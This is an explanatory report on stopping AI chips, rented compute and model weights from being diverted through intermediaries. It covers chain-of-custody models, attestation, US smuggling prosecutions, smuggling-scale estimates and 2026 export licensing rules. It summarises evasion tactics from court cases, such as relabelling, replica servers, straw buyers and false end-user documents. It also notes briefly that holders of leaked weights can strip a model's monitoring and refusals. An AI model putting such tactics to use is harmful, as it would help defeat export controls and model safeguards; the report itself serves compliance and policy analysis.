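# Preventing the diversion of AI chips, rented compute and model weights sold or delivered through intermediaries

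## What diversion means for chips, rented compute and model weights

Diversion occurs when a good or service is passed to a user, place or use other than the one its supplier or licence approved. In artificial intelligence (AI), it concerns chips, rented compute and model weights. AI chips are processors built for the parallel arithmetic that trains and runs AI models. The best known are data-centre graphics processors (GPUs) from the US company NVIDIA, such as the H100. Rented compute is time on chips in someone else's data centre. Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has the file containing them can run the model.

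AI chips, rented compute and model weights often pass through intermediaries. An intermediary is any party between the original supplier and the end user, such as a server builder, a distributor, a freight forwarder or a cloud provider. The end user is the party that finally uses the chip, compute or model. The supplier seldom sees the later handovers, so it depends on a chain of custody, which is an unbroken record of who held an item, when, and in what condition each holder handed it on.

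Much of this vocabulary comes from arms control. The United Nations (2020), in a paper on ammunition, noted that diversion has no universally agreed definition. The paper defined it as any movement, "physical, administrative or otherwise", that unlawfully takes ammunition to an unauthorised end user or an unlawful use. Marsh (2019), in *Preventing Diversion*, defined it more briefly as movement from authorised to unauthorised possession or use. Under either definition, a holder can divert goods without physically moving them, which the term "smuggling" does not cover. For example, a firm that sells its servers to an unapproved buyer has diverted them even if they stay in the same racks.

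The United Nations wording requires a breach of law, which is too narrow for AI. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 removed the export control on model weights, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains. A partner that passes a laboratory's weights to an outsider may now break its contract without breaking any export rule written for weights. The laboratory would still call that diversion, and it fits the definition above.

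### Who wants custody assured

Governments want to prevent diversion so they can enforce export controls. In August 2022 the United States restricted exports of the A100 and H100 to China and Russia, and in October 2023 it extended the licensing requirements to more chips and more countries, according to NVIDIA's *2026 Annual Report* (2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that licenses and polices exports of dual-use goods, enforces these limits through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). BIS (2026) says the purpose is to keep sensitive technology from uses that threaten US national security. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) argues that such controls are only as effective as the means of checking compliance, and that the same means could later support an international agreement on AI.

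A laboratory may place its model weights on a cloud provider's servers, or with a local partner, so that customers in another country can use the model. If the weights leak, the laboratory loses some of its commercial lead. It also can no longer enforce its safeguards, because whoever runs the copy can switch off the monitoring and retrain the model to stop refusing requests.

Donors and public programmes give out computing time for a particular purpose. The US National Science Foundation, for example, launched a pilot in 2024 that gives researchers access to AI computing. A university group that sublets its allocation to a startup has diverted it, even if no adversary is involved and the computing time never crosses a border.

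### The route of a chip

NVIDIA designs its chips and outsources the manufacturing. Foundries such as TMSC and Samsung make the silicon wafers, and contract manufacturers such as Hon Hai, Wistron and Fabrinet assemble, test and package the products. Several companies therefore have possession of a chip before it is sold.

Chips can reach the end user through a short or long chain of sales. NVIDIA's *Segment Information* lists cloud providers and AI model makers among the company's direct customers, and for them the chain may be short. It also lists server builders, system integrators and distributors, which sell the chips on. Avellar and Grunewald name Super Micro, Dell, Lenovo, Gigabyte and HPE as server builders that supply end customers. These firms mount the chips in servers. According to GZERO Media, some of these servers hold only a handful of chips but weigh several thousand pounds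 and are as large as a refrigerator.

In the longest sales route, a distributor buys the servers and sells them to a reseller, who finds the end customer. A few large distributors dominate, notably TD Synnex, Ingram Micro and Arrow Electronics. Resellers are numerous, mostly small and spread around the world, so chip designers and governments know least about the sellers closest to the end user. A designer's legal liability mostly ends at resale, unless the designer knew of a planned diversion.

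The name on the invoice may be a poor guide to where the chips will be used. NVIDIA estimated that 76% of its fiscal 2026 data-centre revenue from customers headquartered in Taiwan was attributable to end customers in the United States and Europe. The figure is an estimate even though NVIDIA designed and sold the chips.

Freight forwarders, carriers and warehouses also handle the goods, though they don't buy them. A forwarder arranges the transport and may file the export declaration on the exporter's behalf. Carriers and warehouses then hold the servers for days or weeks. In the arms trade, UNIDIR's *Preventing Diversion in Conventional Arms Transfers* identifies the use of forwarders and shippers as the key vulnerability in transit. It cites inexperience with licensed cargo, refusal to take responsibility for it, poor security and unauthorised changes of route. Chips may not follow the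 same pattern, but the exposure looks similar. Harithas's *Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance* divides smuggling into procurement, evasion of customs controls, port exit and transshipment. Every stage after procurement takes place while the goods are in transit.

The chips end up with a data-centre operator, which may own the servers and use them, own them and rent them out, or merely house them for someone else. If a Malaysian operator buys an H100 and rents it to a firm in Shanghai, who counts as the end user depends on whether the good in question is the hardware or the computing it performs. UNIDIR reports that the arms trade has no agreed definition of an end user either, and that this uncertainty undermines end-user documents.

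### How the three goods differ

| | AI chip | Rented compute | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| It has reached the intended recipient when | the approved party holds the chip at the approved site, and goes on holding it | the work that runs on the chips is for the approved customer | the approved party can run the model and nobody else has a usable copy |
| After a diversion, the original site has | a gap in the rack, or a substitute | all its hardware, working normally | the original file, unchanged |
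| The supplier can respond by | seeking the chip's return and refusing further sales | cutting off the customer | tracing the source of the leak; it cannot recall the copies |

A chip can be in only one place. If an operator received 1,000 and an inspector counts 990, ten are missing, and whoever has them gained exactly what the operator lost. Chips are therefore the easiest of the three to police, provided that somebody counts them and knows how many there should be. But a chip can be in an approved country and still belong to the wrong owner. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) states that exporters need a licence to supply any company whose ultimate parent is headquartered in China, Macau or certain other countries, wherever the company itself is.

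Counting hardware does not reveal the diversion of rented compute. The customer uses the chips over a network and never receives a chip, a program or a design, as WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains. For years BIS advised that providing computing capacity fell outside the EAR for that reason. Companies based in China that could not lawfully buy the most advanced chips appeared free to rent them in other countries. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) links demand for these rentals to the surge in chip imports into Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand.

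The disagreement was over the October 2023 rule, which restricted chips "for an entity" headquartered in China but did not specify whether a chip in Malaysia that works for a Chinese tenant is "for" that tenant. The November 2026 rule settles this for large amounts of computing power. It covers access through an intermediary and, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), can apply to chips that an operator installed earlier if their use changes. The intended recipient is thus the party whose work the chips perform, which may not be the party that opened the account. The evidence of who that is comes from customer records and usage logs.

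Diversion is even harder to rule out for model weights, because a copy is as good as the original and making one leaves nothing missing from an inventory. The test in the table requires that the approved party has the model, which a delivery receipt can establish, and that nobody else has it, which no document can prove. An intermediary can still carry the file without diversion if the file is encrypted and the intermediary lacks the key. Diversion is hardly an issue for models whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download.

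### Custody models in ISO 22095

Industries that sell certified timber, food and minerals have long had to show that what a buyer receives matches its label. The international standard *Chain of custody* (ISO 22095, 2020) sorts their methods into five models: identity preserved, segregated, controlled blending, mass balance, and book and claim. The models differ in how closely the paperwork tracks the physical goods. ISO wrote them to trace goods back to a source, but they can also be used to follow goods forward to their present holder, as chip control requires. Three of the models have clear counterparts in the chip trade.

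When a chip's **identity is preserved**, anyone with the records can trace it from its serial number to its rack. For example, a server builder logs the serial number of every H100 it receives and records that a given chip went into server 52. The forwarder then signs for server 52, and the operator records that it is in rack 9.

In a **segregated** system, a distributor keeps a locked cage only for chips that it may export to approved buyers in Malaysia. Its records support the claim that every buyer received licensed chips, but they can't show which buyer received which chip because staff count boxes and do not log serial numbers.

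Under **mass balance**, the distributor keeps 250 licensed chips on the same shelves as 750 identical chips without a licence. Over a quarter it ships 250 to approved buyers and sells 750 at home, and the books balance. They would still balance if ten of the licensed chips had gone to an unapproved buyer and ten from another source had replaced them.

Of the five chain-of-custody models ISO compares, only identity preserved can be used to identify the source of a particular item. Likewise, only that model can be used to identify where a particular chip is now. Segregation and mass balance treat the items in a group as interchangeable, so their records can't be used later to distinguish one chip from another. This weakens inspections because, as Avellar and Grunewald point out, inspectors can confirm that the right chips are present only if they have a record of which chips should be there.

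ISO also lets a company use the same chain of custody model as its supplier or a looser one, but never a stricter one. If one distributor only counts boxes, the identity preserved chain therefore ends for everyone downstream. Tracking is easier to restart for chips than for grain, because a later holder can read the serial numbers and begin a new record, though what happened in the gap stays unknown.

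The ISO standard does not work for all three goods. It excludes services as final outputs, so it does not cover rented compute. For model weights, even a perfect identity preserved record tracks only one copy of the file.

### Hashes, signatures, device keys and attestation

A serial number on a label is weak evidence of what a box contains. In the Super Micro case, US prosecutors allege that non-working replicas with serial-number stickers stood in for servers that had already gone to China. Cryptography can tie a record more firmly to a file or a machine.

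A *hash* is a short fingerprint of a file, computed by a function such as SHA-256, which turns a file of any size into a 256-bit number. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing one bit gives a completely different one. Cryptographers designed SHA-256 so that finding two files with the same hash would take an infeasible amount of computation. A laboratory can send a partner the weights by one channel and their hash by another. If the partner computes the same hash from the file, the file arrived unaltered. A match does not show whether somebody copied the file on the way.

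A *digital signature* ties a message to the holder of a key. The signer keeps a private key secret and has a matching public key that anyone may have. The signer uses the private key and the hash of the message to compute a number that anyone can check with the public key, but that nobody can feasibly produce without the private key. If a reseller signs a delivery record for 64 servers, no one can later change 64 to 60 without making the signature invalid. The reseller can still sign a false record, because the signature shows only who made the statement.

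A *device key* is a private key stored inside a chip, in circuitry designed never to release it. The manufacturer signs a certificate that links the matching public key to that individual chip. Unlike a sticker, which can be moved between machines, the key stays in the chip unless a physical or technical attack on the chip succeeds.

*Attestation* is a signed statement by a device, made with its device key, that proves its identity and the software it runs. It works in steps:

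1. A checker sends the chip a fresh random number.
2. The chip hashes the software it has loaded and signs those hashes together with the random number.
3. The checker verifies the manufacturer's certificate and then the signature.
4. The checker compares the hashes with a list of approved software versions.

The random number prevents anyone from replaying an old answer. If every step succeeds, a genuine chip with a known identity, running known software, has just responded. In the Super Micro case, the check that allegedly failed compared labels with a list. A request for attestation would have exposed the replicas, since a non-working machine returns no signature.

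Attestation does not reveal where a chip is or who is using it. The signature is the same whether the chip is in Singapore or Shanghai, and whether or not its user is permitted. To estimate location, Avellar and Grunewald propose timing the exchange from landmark servers, which are trusted computers at known places, because a quick reply limits how far away the chip can be. For weights, attestation makes confidential computing possible, in which a laboratory releases the decryption key only after verifying the hardware's identity and the software it is running.

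## Known cases of chip diversion and estimates of its scale

Most public knowledge of chip diversion comes from US criminal cases, few of which have ended. An indictment contains only what prosecutors intend to prove. A guilty plea is stronger evidence, but it doesn't prove the case against other defendants. Prosecutors have brought no charges in one of the largest suspected cases, Megaspeed, where the suspicion is based largely on a count that found fewer chips than expected.

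### Super Micro and OBON

In March 2026 US prosecutors charged three people connected with the server builder Super Micro: co-founder Yih-Shyan Liaw, Taiwan office manager Ruei-Tsang Chang, and outside broker Ting-Wei Sun. According to the Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, the three had a company in Southeast Asia buy about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, many of them intended for customers in China. Prosecutors call the buyer "Company-1". Bloomberg identified it as OBON, a Bangkok firm that was supposedly building AI infrastructure in Thailand, according to Engadget's *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse*. The Wire China's *Inside Job* (2026) estimates that one in every 20 dollars Super Micro earned from 2024 to 2025 came from sales to the front company.

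Super Micro often assembled the servers in the United States, moved them to its own facilities in Taiwan and delivered them to the buyer elsewhere in Southeast Asia. A logistics company then allegedly repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. The $2.5 billion is the total the buyer bought, and less than that may have reached China. Prosecutors give a figure for arrivals only for late April to mid-May 2025, when they say at least $510 million worth of servers reached China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) reproduces their allegation that most of the servers went to China and that the buyer had no capacity to store or use so many.

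The document check failed first, when Super Micro approved the sales based on false documents that named the buyer as the end user. One of the people allegedly behind those documents sat on Super Micro's board. According to Blockport's *Three Tied to Super Micro, OBON Indicted in Nvidia Chip Case*, the company paused shipments for an audit in October 2024 but later resumed them. A physical check then failed in August 2025, when Super Micro audited a rented warehouse that the defendants had allegedly stocked with the non-working replicas mentioned earlier. Prosecutors say the defendants prepared some of the same replicas for a Commerce Department inspection that December.

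Fortune (2026) reports that in August 2025 a broker sent Liaw a Justice Department press release about people arrested for smuggling AI chips. Liaw replied with sobbing emojis and, prosecutors allege, continued the scheme.

Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls (AsiaOne, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, 2026). Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and the trial has moved to March 2027 (Patel, *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*, 2026). The Justice Department listed Chang as a fugitive when it announced the charges. Super Micro is not a defendant, and US authorities had not charged OBON as of May 2026. Alibaba, which press reports named among the final users, denies any dealings with Super Micro or OBON.

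### Megaspeed

Megaspeed is a Singaporean cloud provider founded in 2023. By November 2025 it had imported at least $4.6 billion of NVIDIA hardware, containing at least 136,000 GPUs, according to reporting that Epoch AI cites. NVIDIA's staff visited Megaspeed's sites and catalogued servers and racks equivalent to about 86,000 GPUs, which leaves about 50,000 unaccounted for. C4ADS, a research organisation that works from trade and company records, adds that Megaspeed has a network of ultimate owners who may have ties to China (C4ADS, 2026).

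Uninstalled servers explain at least part of a shortfall of this kind. NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that servers often sit in boxes for weeks or months before being installed. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) reports that he also said in this testimony that Megaspeed had not seemed to want NVIDIA "to look at all the boxes". An inspector allowed to open only some of the boxes cannot tell uninstalled chips from missing ones. A complete count by serial number would have distinguished them.

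The Commerce Department opened an investigation into Megaspeed in 2024 and asked for NVIDIA's sales records in May 2025, according to IBTimes UK's *'You Want Us To Believe You're This Naive?'*. NVIDIA put Megaspeed on its no-sale list the next month. Huang testified that NVIDIA had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips but was still looking. The Justice Department is also investigating, and the Commerce Department added Megaspeed to a trade blacklist in November 2026.

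Press figures for the case vary widely. CBS News' *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say* puts Megaspeed's purchases at up to $13 billion, far above the $4.6 billion in imports. The Information, citing people close to former Megaspeed executive Alice Huang, reported that at least $7.5 billion worth of chips had reached Chinese companies through firms linked to her. Neither press figure comes from a court document.

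### Hao Global, Operation Gatekeeper and Earthmade

The firmest evidence concerns a much smaller scheme. Alan Hao Hsu of Texas and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty to smuggling and unlawful export on 10 October 2025, according to the Justice Department's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. Between October 2024 and May 2025, they exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. They falsified shipping papers to hide what the goods were and who would receive them. More than $50 million in wire transfers from China helped pay for the scheme.

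The $160 million includes attempted exports, so it overstates the value of the chips that left the US. In KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025), the US attorney credits law enforcement with keeping about $100 million worth of chips in the country. If that sum is part of the $160 million, about $60 million worth got out. That is roughly consistent with Epoch AI's count, based on the plea deal, of 1,776 H100s reaching China.

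Hsu bought from a supplier in North Carolina. A know-your-customer check, in which a supplier asks who a buyer is, who owns it and what it will do with the goods, should have stopped the sale, because Hao Global was a shell company with almost no assets that was ordering millions of dollars' worth of chips. Hsu agreed to cooperate with the authorities, Covering Katy News reports, and faced up to 10 years in prison on the smuggling count at a sentencing set for 18 February 2026.

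The same investigation, Operation Gatekeeper, led to charges against two other men, Fanyue Gong and Benlin Yuan. Prosecutors allege that Gong's associates obtained GPUs through straw purchasers, and that workers in US warehouses replaced the NVIDIA labels with those of an invented brand before declaring the goods as generic computer parts. Yuan allegedly helped find people to inspect the relabelled goods and agreed to tell them not to mention China. If the allegations are true, a customs check that only compared labels with paperwork would have missed the relabelling, because the two matched. An inspector could have caught it by opening a box and recognising an H100.

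L.A. Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026) reports that in October 2026 federal agents arrested Greg Lui, the owner of Earthmade Computer in California, on charges of smuggling more than $300 million worth of hardware to China. Lui allegedly gave suppliers documents naming end users in countries such as Malaysia and Singapore, where, according to the paper, such hardware could be sent without a licence. One order was for 27 servers with H100 chips, at about $7.6 million. A packing list showed them going to Kuala Lumpur, but soon afterwards an alleged co-conspirator emailed a Malaysian official that all 27 had gone to China.

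Courts have imposed few sentences so far. In June 2026, a federal court in California sentenced a Chinese national to one year and one day in prison for conspiring to export AI chips (Clough, 2026, *Chinese National Gets 1 Year In AI Chip Export Scheme*).

### The Taiwanese charges

In August 2026, prosecutors in Taiwan charged nine people over 74 servers worth nearly $40 million, which contained Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100. The group allegedly worked with staff at Super Micro and with an NVIDIA employee, who is among the nine, and sent the servers into China by sea, by air and by truck from Hong Kong. The New York Times obtained the indictment, and its account appears in The Business Times as *Nvidia ignored warning signs as Chinese chip smuggling fears rose*.

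Huang had argued in 2025 that a Blackwell system, at nearly two tonnes, was too large to smuggle. One of the Taiwanese defendants asked in a text message for a driver with a forklift to handle the weight.

NVIDIA requires buyers of high-end servers to certify where and how they will use the machines and to accept in-person inspections. If the charges are true, neither requirement prevented the diversion. Both rely on the honesty of the people who sign the forms and arrange the visits, and the accused in this case include an insider. A check that did not rely on those people, such as a remote test of the servers' location, would have been harder to evade.

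### What The New York Times found inside NVIDIA

The Times investigation, published in December 2026, found that only about three dozen of NVIDIA's 42,000 employees work on trade compliance, and that since 2022 the company has spent more on lobbying in Washington than on expanding that team. In the spring of 2025, four NVIDIA executives told Gregory Allen, then a think-tank researcher, that they checked where customers were incorporated, who was backing them, whether they had Chinese owners and whether they had enough electricity to run the chips. Allen recalls them claiming that these checks made smuggling impossible.

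NVIDIA's block list has not always kept its hardware from the companies on it. Shipping records described in Korea JoongAng Daily's *Nvidia hardware worth $800 million reached a firm* show that hardware worth more than $800 million reached Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary between October 2025 and February 2026, months after the block. Most of it was listed as containing Blackwell chips. NVIDIA has seen some of the records and has not explained them. Its general counsel, Tim Teter, said only that the "voluntary block remains in place". The block may have covered only NVIDIA's direct sales, which would have left intermediaries, such as the server builders it supplies, free to sell to Megaspeed.

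NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, also had a conflict of interest. He has acknowledged an affair with Alice Huang, who is no relation, and did not report it to the board. An internal schedule listed meetings with her and Megaspeed in Beijing a month after the block, but it is not known whether they took place. US intelligence officials say that she passed information to Chinese intelligence, which China denies.

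NVIDIA says it takes smuggling allegations seriously and is cooperating with investigators. It will appoint a chief compliance officer and require buyers outside the United States to run software that reports where their servers are. When officials suggested that OBON's lack of data-centre capacity should have been a warning, an NVIDIA spokesperson answered that a startup's growth plan in a friendly country is an opportunity. Daniel Newman, a technology analyst, told the Times that US rules had been hard to follow and that "checking the box was sufficient" in the industry at the time.

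NVIDIA chief Jensen Huang told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it," according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling*. In November 2025 he had told Bloomberg that the company had found "no diversion", and Engadget's *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony* describes senators reading those words back to him. Huang maintained that NVIDIA never knowingly diverted chips and attributed the diversion to "our customers' customers' customer". Lawmakers said that Huang had presented Teter as responsible for export compliance but that Teter told them he was not, so it is unclear who was in charge of preventing diversion.

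### How Epoch AI estimates the total

In April 2026, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, published the most detailed public estimate of the scale of chip diversion. The estimate is in H100-equivalents, a unit equal to the computing capacity of one H100 chip. A newer Blackwell-generation B200 counts as about two and a half.

The researchers first listed the allegations made in 2024 and 2025, leaving out attempts known to have failed. These allegations cover about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. The Super Micro case accounts for 141,000 of the H100-equivalents and the Megaspeed case for 111,000. Together they make up nearly nine-tenths of the H100-equivalent total, and neither has gone to trial.

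They then lowered the figures, assuming that Super Micro servers worth between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion went to China, along with between zero and 50,000 of the missing Megaspeed GPUs. They made a further reduction by treating the reporting as about 80% accurate overall.

Epoch AI then divided by a detection rate, the share of all smuggled computing power that has come to light. Nobody has measured this rate for chips, so Epoch AI drew on evidence about tax evasion (25% detected) and corporate fraud (33%) and chose a median of 25%. It expects a higher rate than for some other illicit trades because catching a repeat offender also exposes the earlier shipments. The main text gives a 90% interval of 10% to 80%, but a note gives the upper bound as 60%. A simulation that repeatedly drew random values for all these quantities produced a median of 530,000 H100-equivalents and a 90% interval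 of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

Epoch AI gives no totals for particular detection rates, but its midpoints allow a rough calculation. Three-quarters of the Super Micro figure, half of the Megaspeed figure and all of the rest make about 191,000 H100-equivalents. Taking 80% of that leaves 153,000, which is then divided by the detection rate:

| Share of smuggling detected | Implied total in H100-equivalents |
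|---|---|
| 10% | 1,530,000 |
| 25% | 612,000 |
| 80% | 191,000 |

The estimate varies by a factor of eight, and its low and high ends almost match those of Epoch AI's interval. Most of the uncertainty on this side therefore comes from one number taken from other kinds of crime.

The true detection rate may be low. Former officials and others told CBS News that dozens of Commerce Department investigations involving NVIDIA chips nearly stopped in 2025. A spokesman for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick calls any claim of interference "completely false". However, a scheme worth billions of dollars is hard to hide for long, so the share of diverted chips that is detected could be much higher than the share of smugglers who are caught.

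Epoch AI's second estimate starts with the dealers who sell smuggled chips inside China. In 2024, The Wall Street Journal reported more than 70 distributors and The New York Times reported nearly 100 stores. Epoch AI assumed 38 to 150 vendors for that year and 20 to 200 for 2025, each selling between 204 and 12,000 chips a year. It raised the upper limit for April to July 2025, when the United States restricted the H20, a weaker chip that NVIDIA had designed for China, and the Financial Times found one dealer selling nearly $400 million worth of chips. It then scaled up the result, assuming that about 82% of smuggled chips pass through such dealers.

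These ranges allow for a market of anywhere from under 8,000 chips a year (38 vendors selling 204 each) to 1.8 million (150 vendors selling 12,000 each). Such extremes are unlikely because vendors differ from one another in the model, but its resale estimate still runs from 230,000 to 2.3 million H100-equivalents, with a median of 700,000.

Epoch AI combined the two estimates by taking a weighted average of random draws from each, with more weight on the diversion estimate. The result is a median of 660,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is closer to the resale figure, despite the weighting, because both distributions have a long tail of high values, and a very high draw from either one raises the average. Averaging also narrows the interval, which would be fully justified only if the errors in the two estimates were independent. The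 interval is probably somewhat too narrow because the estimates share some evidence. Several dealers appear in both lists, and some of the chips that the Financial Times traced may be Super Micro's.

If the median estimate is right, smuggled chips make up about a third of China's AI computing. The estimate excludes chips that Chinese customers rent in other countries, a practice the November 2026 BIS rule restricts.

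### Other estimates

Two earlier estimates came out lower. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, put the number of chips smuggled in 2024 at about 140,000, with a 90% interval of 20,000 to 800,000. Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk, used that as the starting point for a 2025 figure. Epoch AI's comparison gives these central values, which do not add up exactly because each comes from a separate distribution:

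| | Earlier estimate, chips | Epoch AI, chips | Earlier estimate, H100-equivalents | Epoch AI, H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 (CNAS) | 136,000 | 169,000 | 103,000 | 159,000 |
| 2025 (ChinaTalk) | 216,000 | 280,000 | 312,000 | 480,000 |
| Both years | 378,000 | 466,000 | 452,000 | 663,000 |

Epoch AI's total is 23% higher in chips but 47% higher in computing capacity, because it assumes that smugglers moved newer models, with B200s and B300s making up about half of the 2025 chips. The three estimates roughly agree, but this gives less support than agreement between independent estimates would, since ChinaTalk built on the CNAS figure and Epoch AI modelled the resale part of its estimate on the CNAS method.

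C4ADS counted only chips that available records mention explicitly, and its figures are much smaller than other estimates. It identified 50 shipments of restricted NVIDIA GPUs, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) also found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted chips, worth $1.7 million, in procurement contracts from July 2025 to mid-January 2026. The buyers often included them in large orders for many products, where a single GPU is easy to miss. C4ADS considers its findings almost certainly an undercount. They are good evidence of the routes and the buyers, but of little use for estimating the total.

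### Where custody broke

In most of these cases custody broke, or allegedly broke, after a buyer had taken delivery.

| Case | Stage at which custody broke | Check that failed | What would have caught it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Super Micro and OBON (one guilty plea, otherwise alleged) | After delivery to the buyer in Southeast Asia | End-user documents, then a warehouse audit | Switching on a sample of servers |
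| Megaspeed (under investigation) | Between import and installation, if at all | A partial count of the boxes | A full count by serial number |
| Hao Global (guilty pleas) | At the first sale, inside the United States | The supplier's know-your-customer check | A look at the buyer's assets and funding |
| Gong and Yuan (charged) | At purchase by straw buyers, before export | Labels and shipping papers | Opening the boxes |
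| Earthmade (charged) | After arrival in Malaysia or Singapore | End-user documents | A visit to the named end users |
| Taiwan, 74 servers (charged) | After the sale, on the way to China | The buyer's certificate and in-person inspection | A location check independent of the seller's staff |

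## Setting licence terms and vetting buyers before the sale

Most of the schemes described above began with a sale that someone could have refused. Whether US law required the seller to refuse depended on whether the sale needed a licence and, if not, on what the seller knew about the buyer.

A licence assigns responsibility in writing. It names the exporter, the consignees, the end user, the quantity and the permitted use, and BIS can attach conditions, such as a duty to report deliveries. Under the EAR, the licensee is responsible for every condition unless the licence assigns it to someone else, and must tell the other parties in writing which conditions bind them. A sale that needs no licence has no such document. According to Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips*, a company in Singapore could buy advanced AI chips for its data centres without a licence until November 2026,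 so the main safeguard was the seller's own judgement.

### Knowledge, red flags and resale

Under the EAR, a seller has "knowledge" that goods will go to a prohibited user if it is certain or nearly certain that they will, or if it is aware of a high probability that they will. BIS and the courts can infer this awareness from evidence that the seller consciously disregarded facts or deliberately avoided learning them.

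A red flag is a fact about a transaction that obliges the seller to inquire further before going ahead. Avellar and Grunewald give the examples of an order that does not fit the buyer's stated needs and a request for a configuration unsuited to the declared location. The sale can proceed if the buyer's answers explain the oddity; otherwise, the seller should hold off or raise the matter with BIS. BIS also forbids "self-blinding", such as telling sales staff to discourage customers from discussing how they will use the goods. A seller that keeps itself ignorant this way may still count as having knowledge.

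ALX Solutions, a small exporter in California, allegedly raised several red flags. US prosecutors charged two Chinese nationals over its exports in August 2025, and Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem* (2026) summarises the complaint. The company was founded 20 days after BIS began requiring licences for the chips it exported. It allegedly sold to firms that had never used such chips and had no infrastructure for them, named freight forwarders as the final recipients, and took payment from firms that received none of the goods. It also failed an end-use check in Singapore, in which BIS officials visit a foreign buyer. An attentive supplier, forwarder or bank could have seen most of these facts, apart from the failed check.

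However, BIS's guidance places no general duty on sellers to verify what customers tell them when there are no red flags, and a seller that asks few questions will find few red flags. The November 2026 rule narrows this gap for data centres as part of its new control on rented compute, by requiring exporters to find out how a foreign data centre vets its own customers. Lawyers disagree about what follows if the data centre won't answer. Holland & Knight and WilmerHale read the rule as presuming that the exporter knows of a prohibited use, whereas A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) and National Law Review (2026) treat the silence as a red flag, which the exporter might still resolve with other evidence.

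Suppose a server builder in California sells 100 servers to a distributor in Singapore. The distributor sells them to a reseller in Kuala Lumpur, which ships them to Shenzhen without a licence. The reseller has broken the EAR, even though it is a Malaysian company acting in Malaysia, because the rules apply to the goods wherever they are. The distributor is liable if it knew, in the broad sense, what the reseller intended. The same test applies to the server builder and to NVIDIA. They did not deal with the reseller and would seldom have evidence about it, so liability is clearest for the firms that are smallest and farthest from US authorities.

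BIS can impose civil penalties on a foreign firm on its own authority, while a criminal case requires the Justice Department to obtain an indictment and usually an extradition. In January 2026 a European company agreed to pay $1.5 million to settle a case in which its Chinese subsidiary had passed chip-making items to a Chinese plant on the Entity List, BIS's list of foreign parties that exporters may not supply without a licence. Tracing chips through a foreign reseller is harder because, as Avellar and Grunewald point out, it requires access to company records and perhaps inspections, and the United States needs the other government's cooperation for both.

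### Destination rules since November 2026

A licence requirement based on destination depends less on what the seller knows, because the seller has to apply even if the buyer looks respectable. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule in force since 19 November 2026, requires a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. BIS considers the risk of diversion in these five countries unacceptable. The requirement applies whatever the chips are for. It also covers transfers within each country, so the reseller in Kuala Lumpur would now generally need a licence even to sell to another company in the city.

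The table shows how the five countries compare with other destinations.

| Destination | Licence for advanced AI chips | How BIS reviews applications |
|---|---|---|
| China, Macau and countries under a US arms embargo | Required | Case by case for the H200 and weaker chips going to China or Macau, otherwise a presumption of denial |
| Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil | Required, unless the recipient is US-headquartered and the supplier reports monthly | Case by case |
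| United Arab Emirates | Required, unless BIS has preapproved all the parties | Presumption of approval |
| Other countries in BIS's national-security and missile-technology groups, apart from some close partners | Required | Presumption of approval |
| Elsewhere | Not required for the destination, but required if the buyer's ultimate parent is in China, Macau or an embargoed country | Presumption of denial for such buyers, with some exceptions |

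For the five countries, BIS weighs US national security, the strength of each country's export controls and its cooperation on enforcement. The Commerce Secretary can add countries to the list. The department plans to watch for governments that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions or further licence requirements. Shipments already in transit in November had 30 days to arrive under the old terms.

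The exception for US-headquartered recipients also covers foreign subsidiaries with an American ultimate parent, such as a US cloud provider's data centre in Malaysia. In return, the supplier reports to BIS by the first business day of the following month. According to National Law Review, the report includes the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination, any further end users, the product, the quantity, the date and the total processing performance (TPP), the measure of chip speed in US export rules. It does not include serial numbers, so BIS cannot tell from the reports which individual chips a recipient received.

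An American headquarters is also weak evidence that a company is reliable, since Hao Global and Earthmade were both American companies. The reports would be more useful if BIS compared the quantities with what each recipient's sites can hold.

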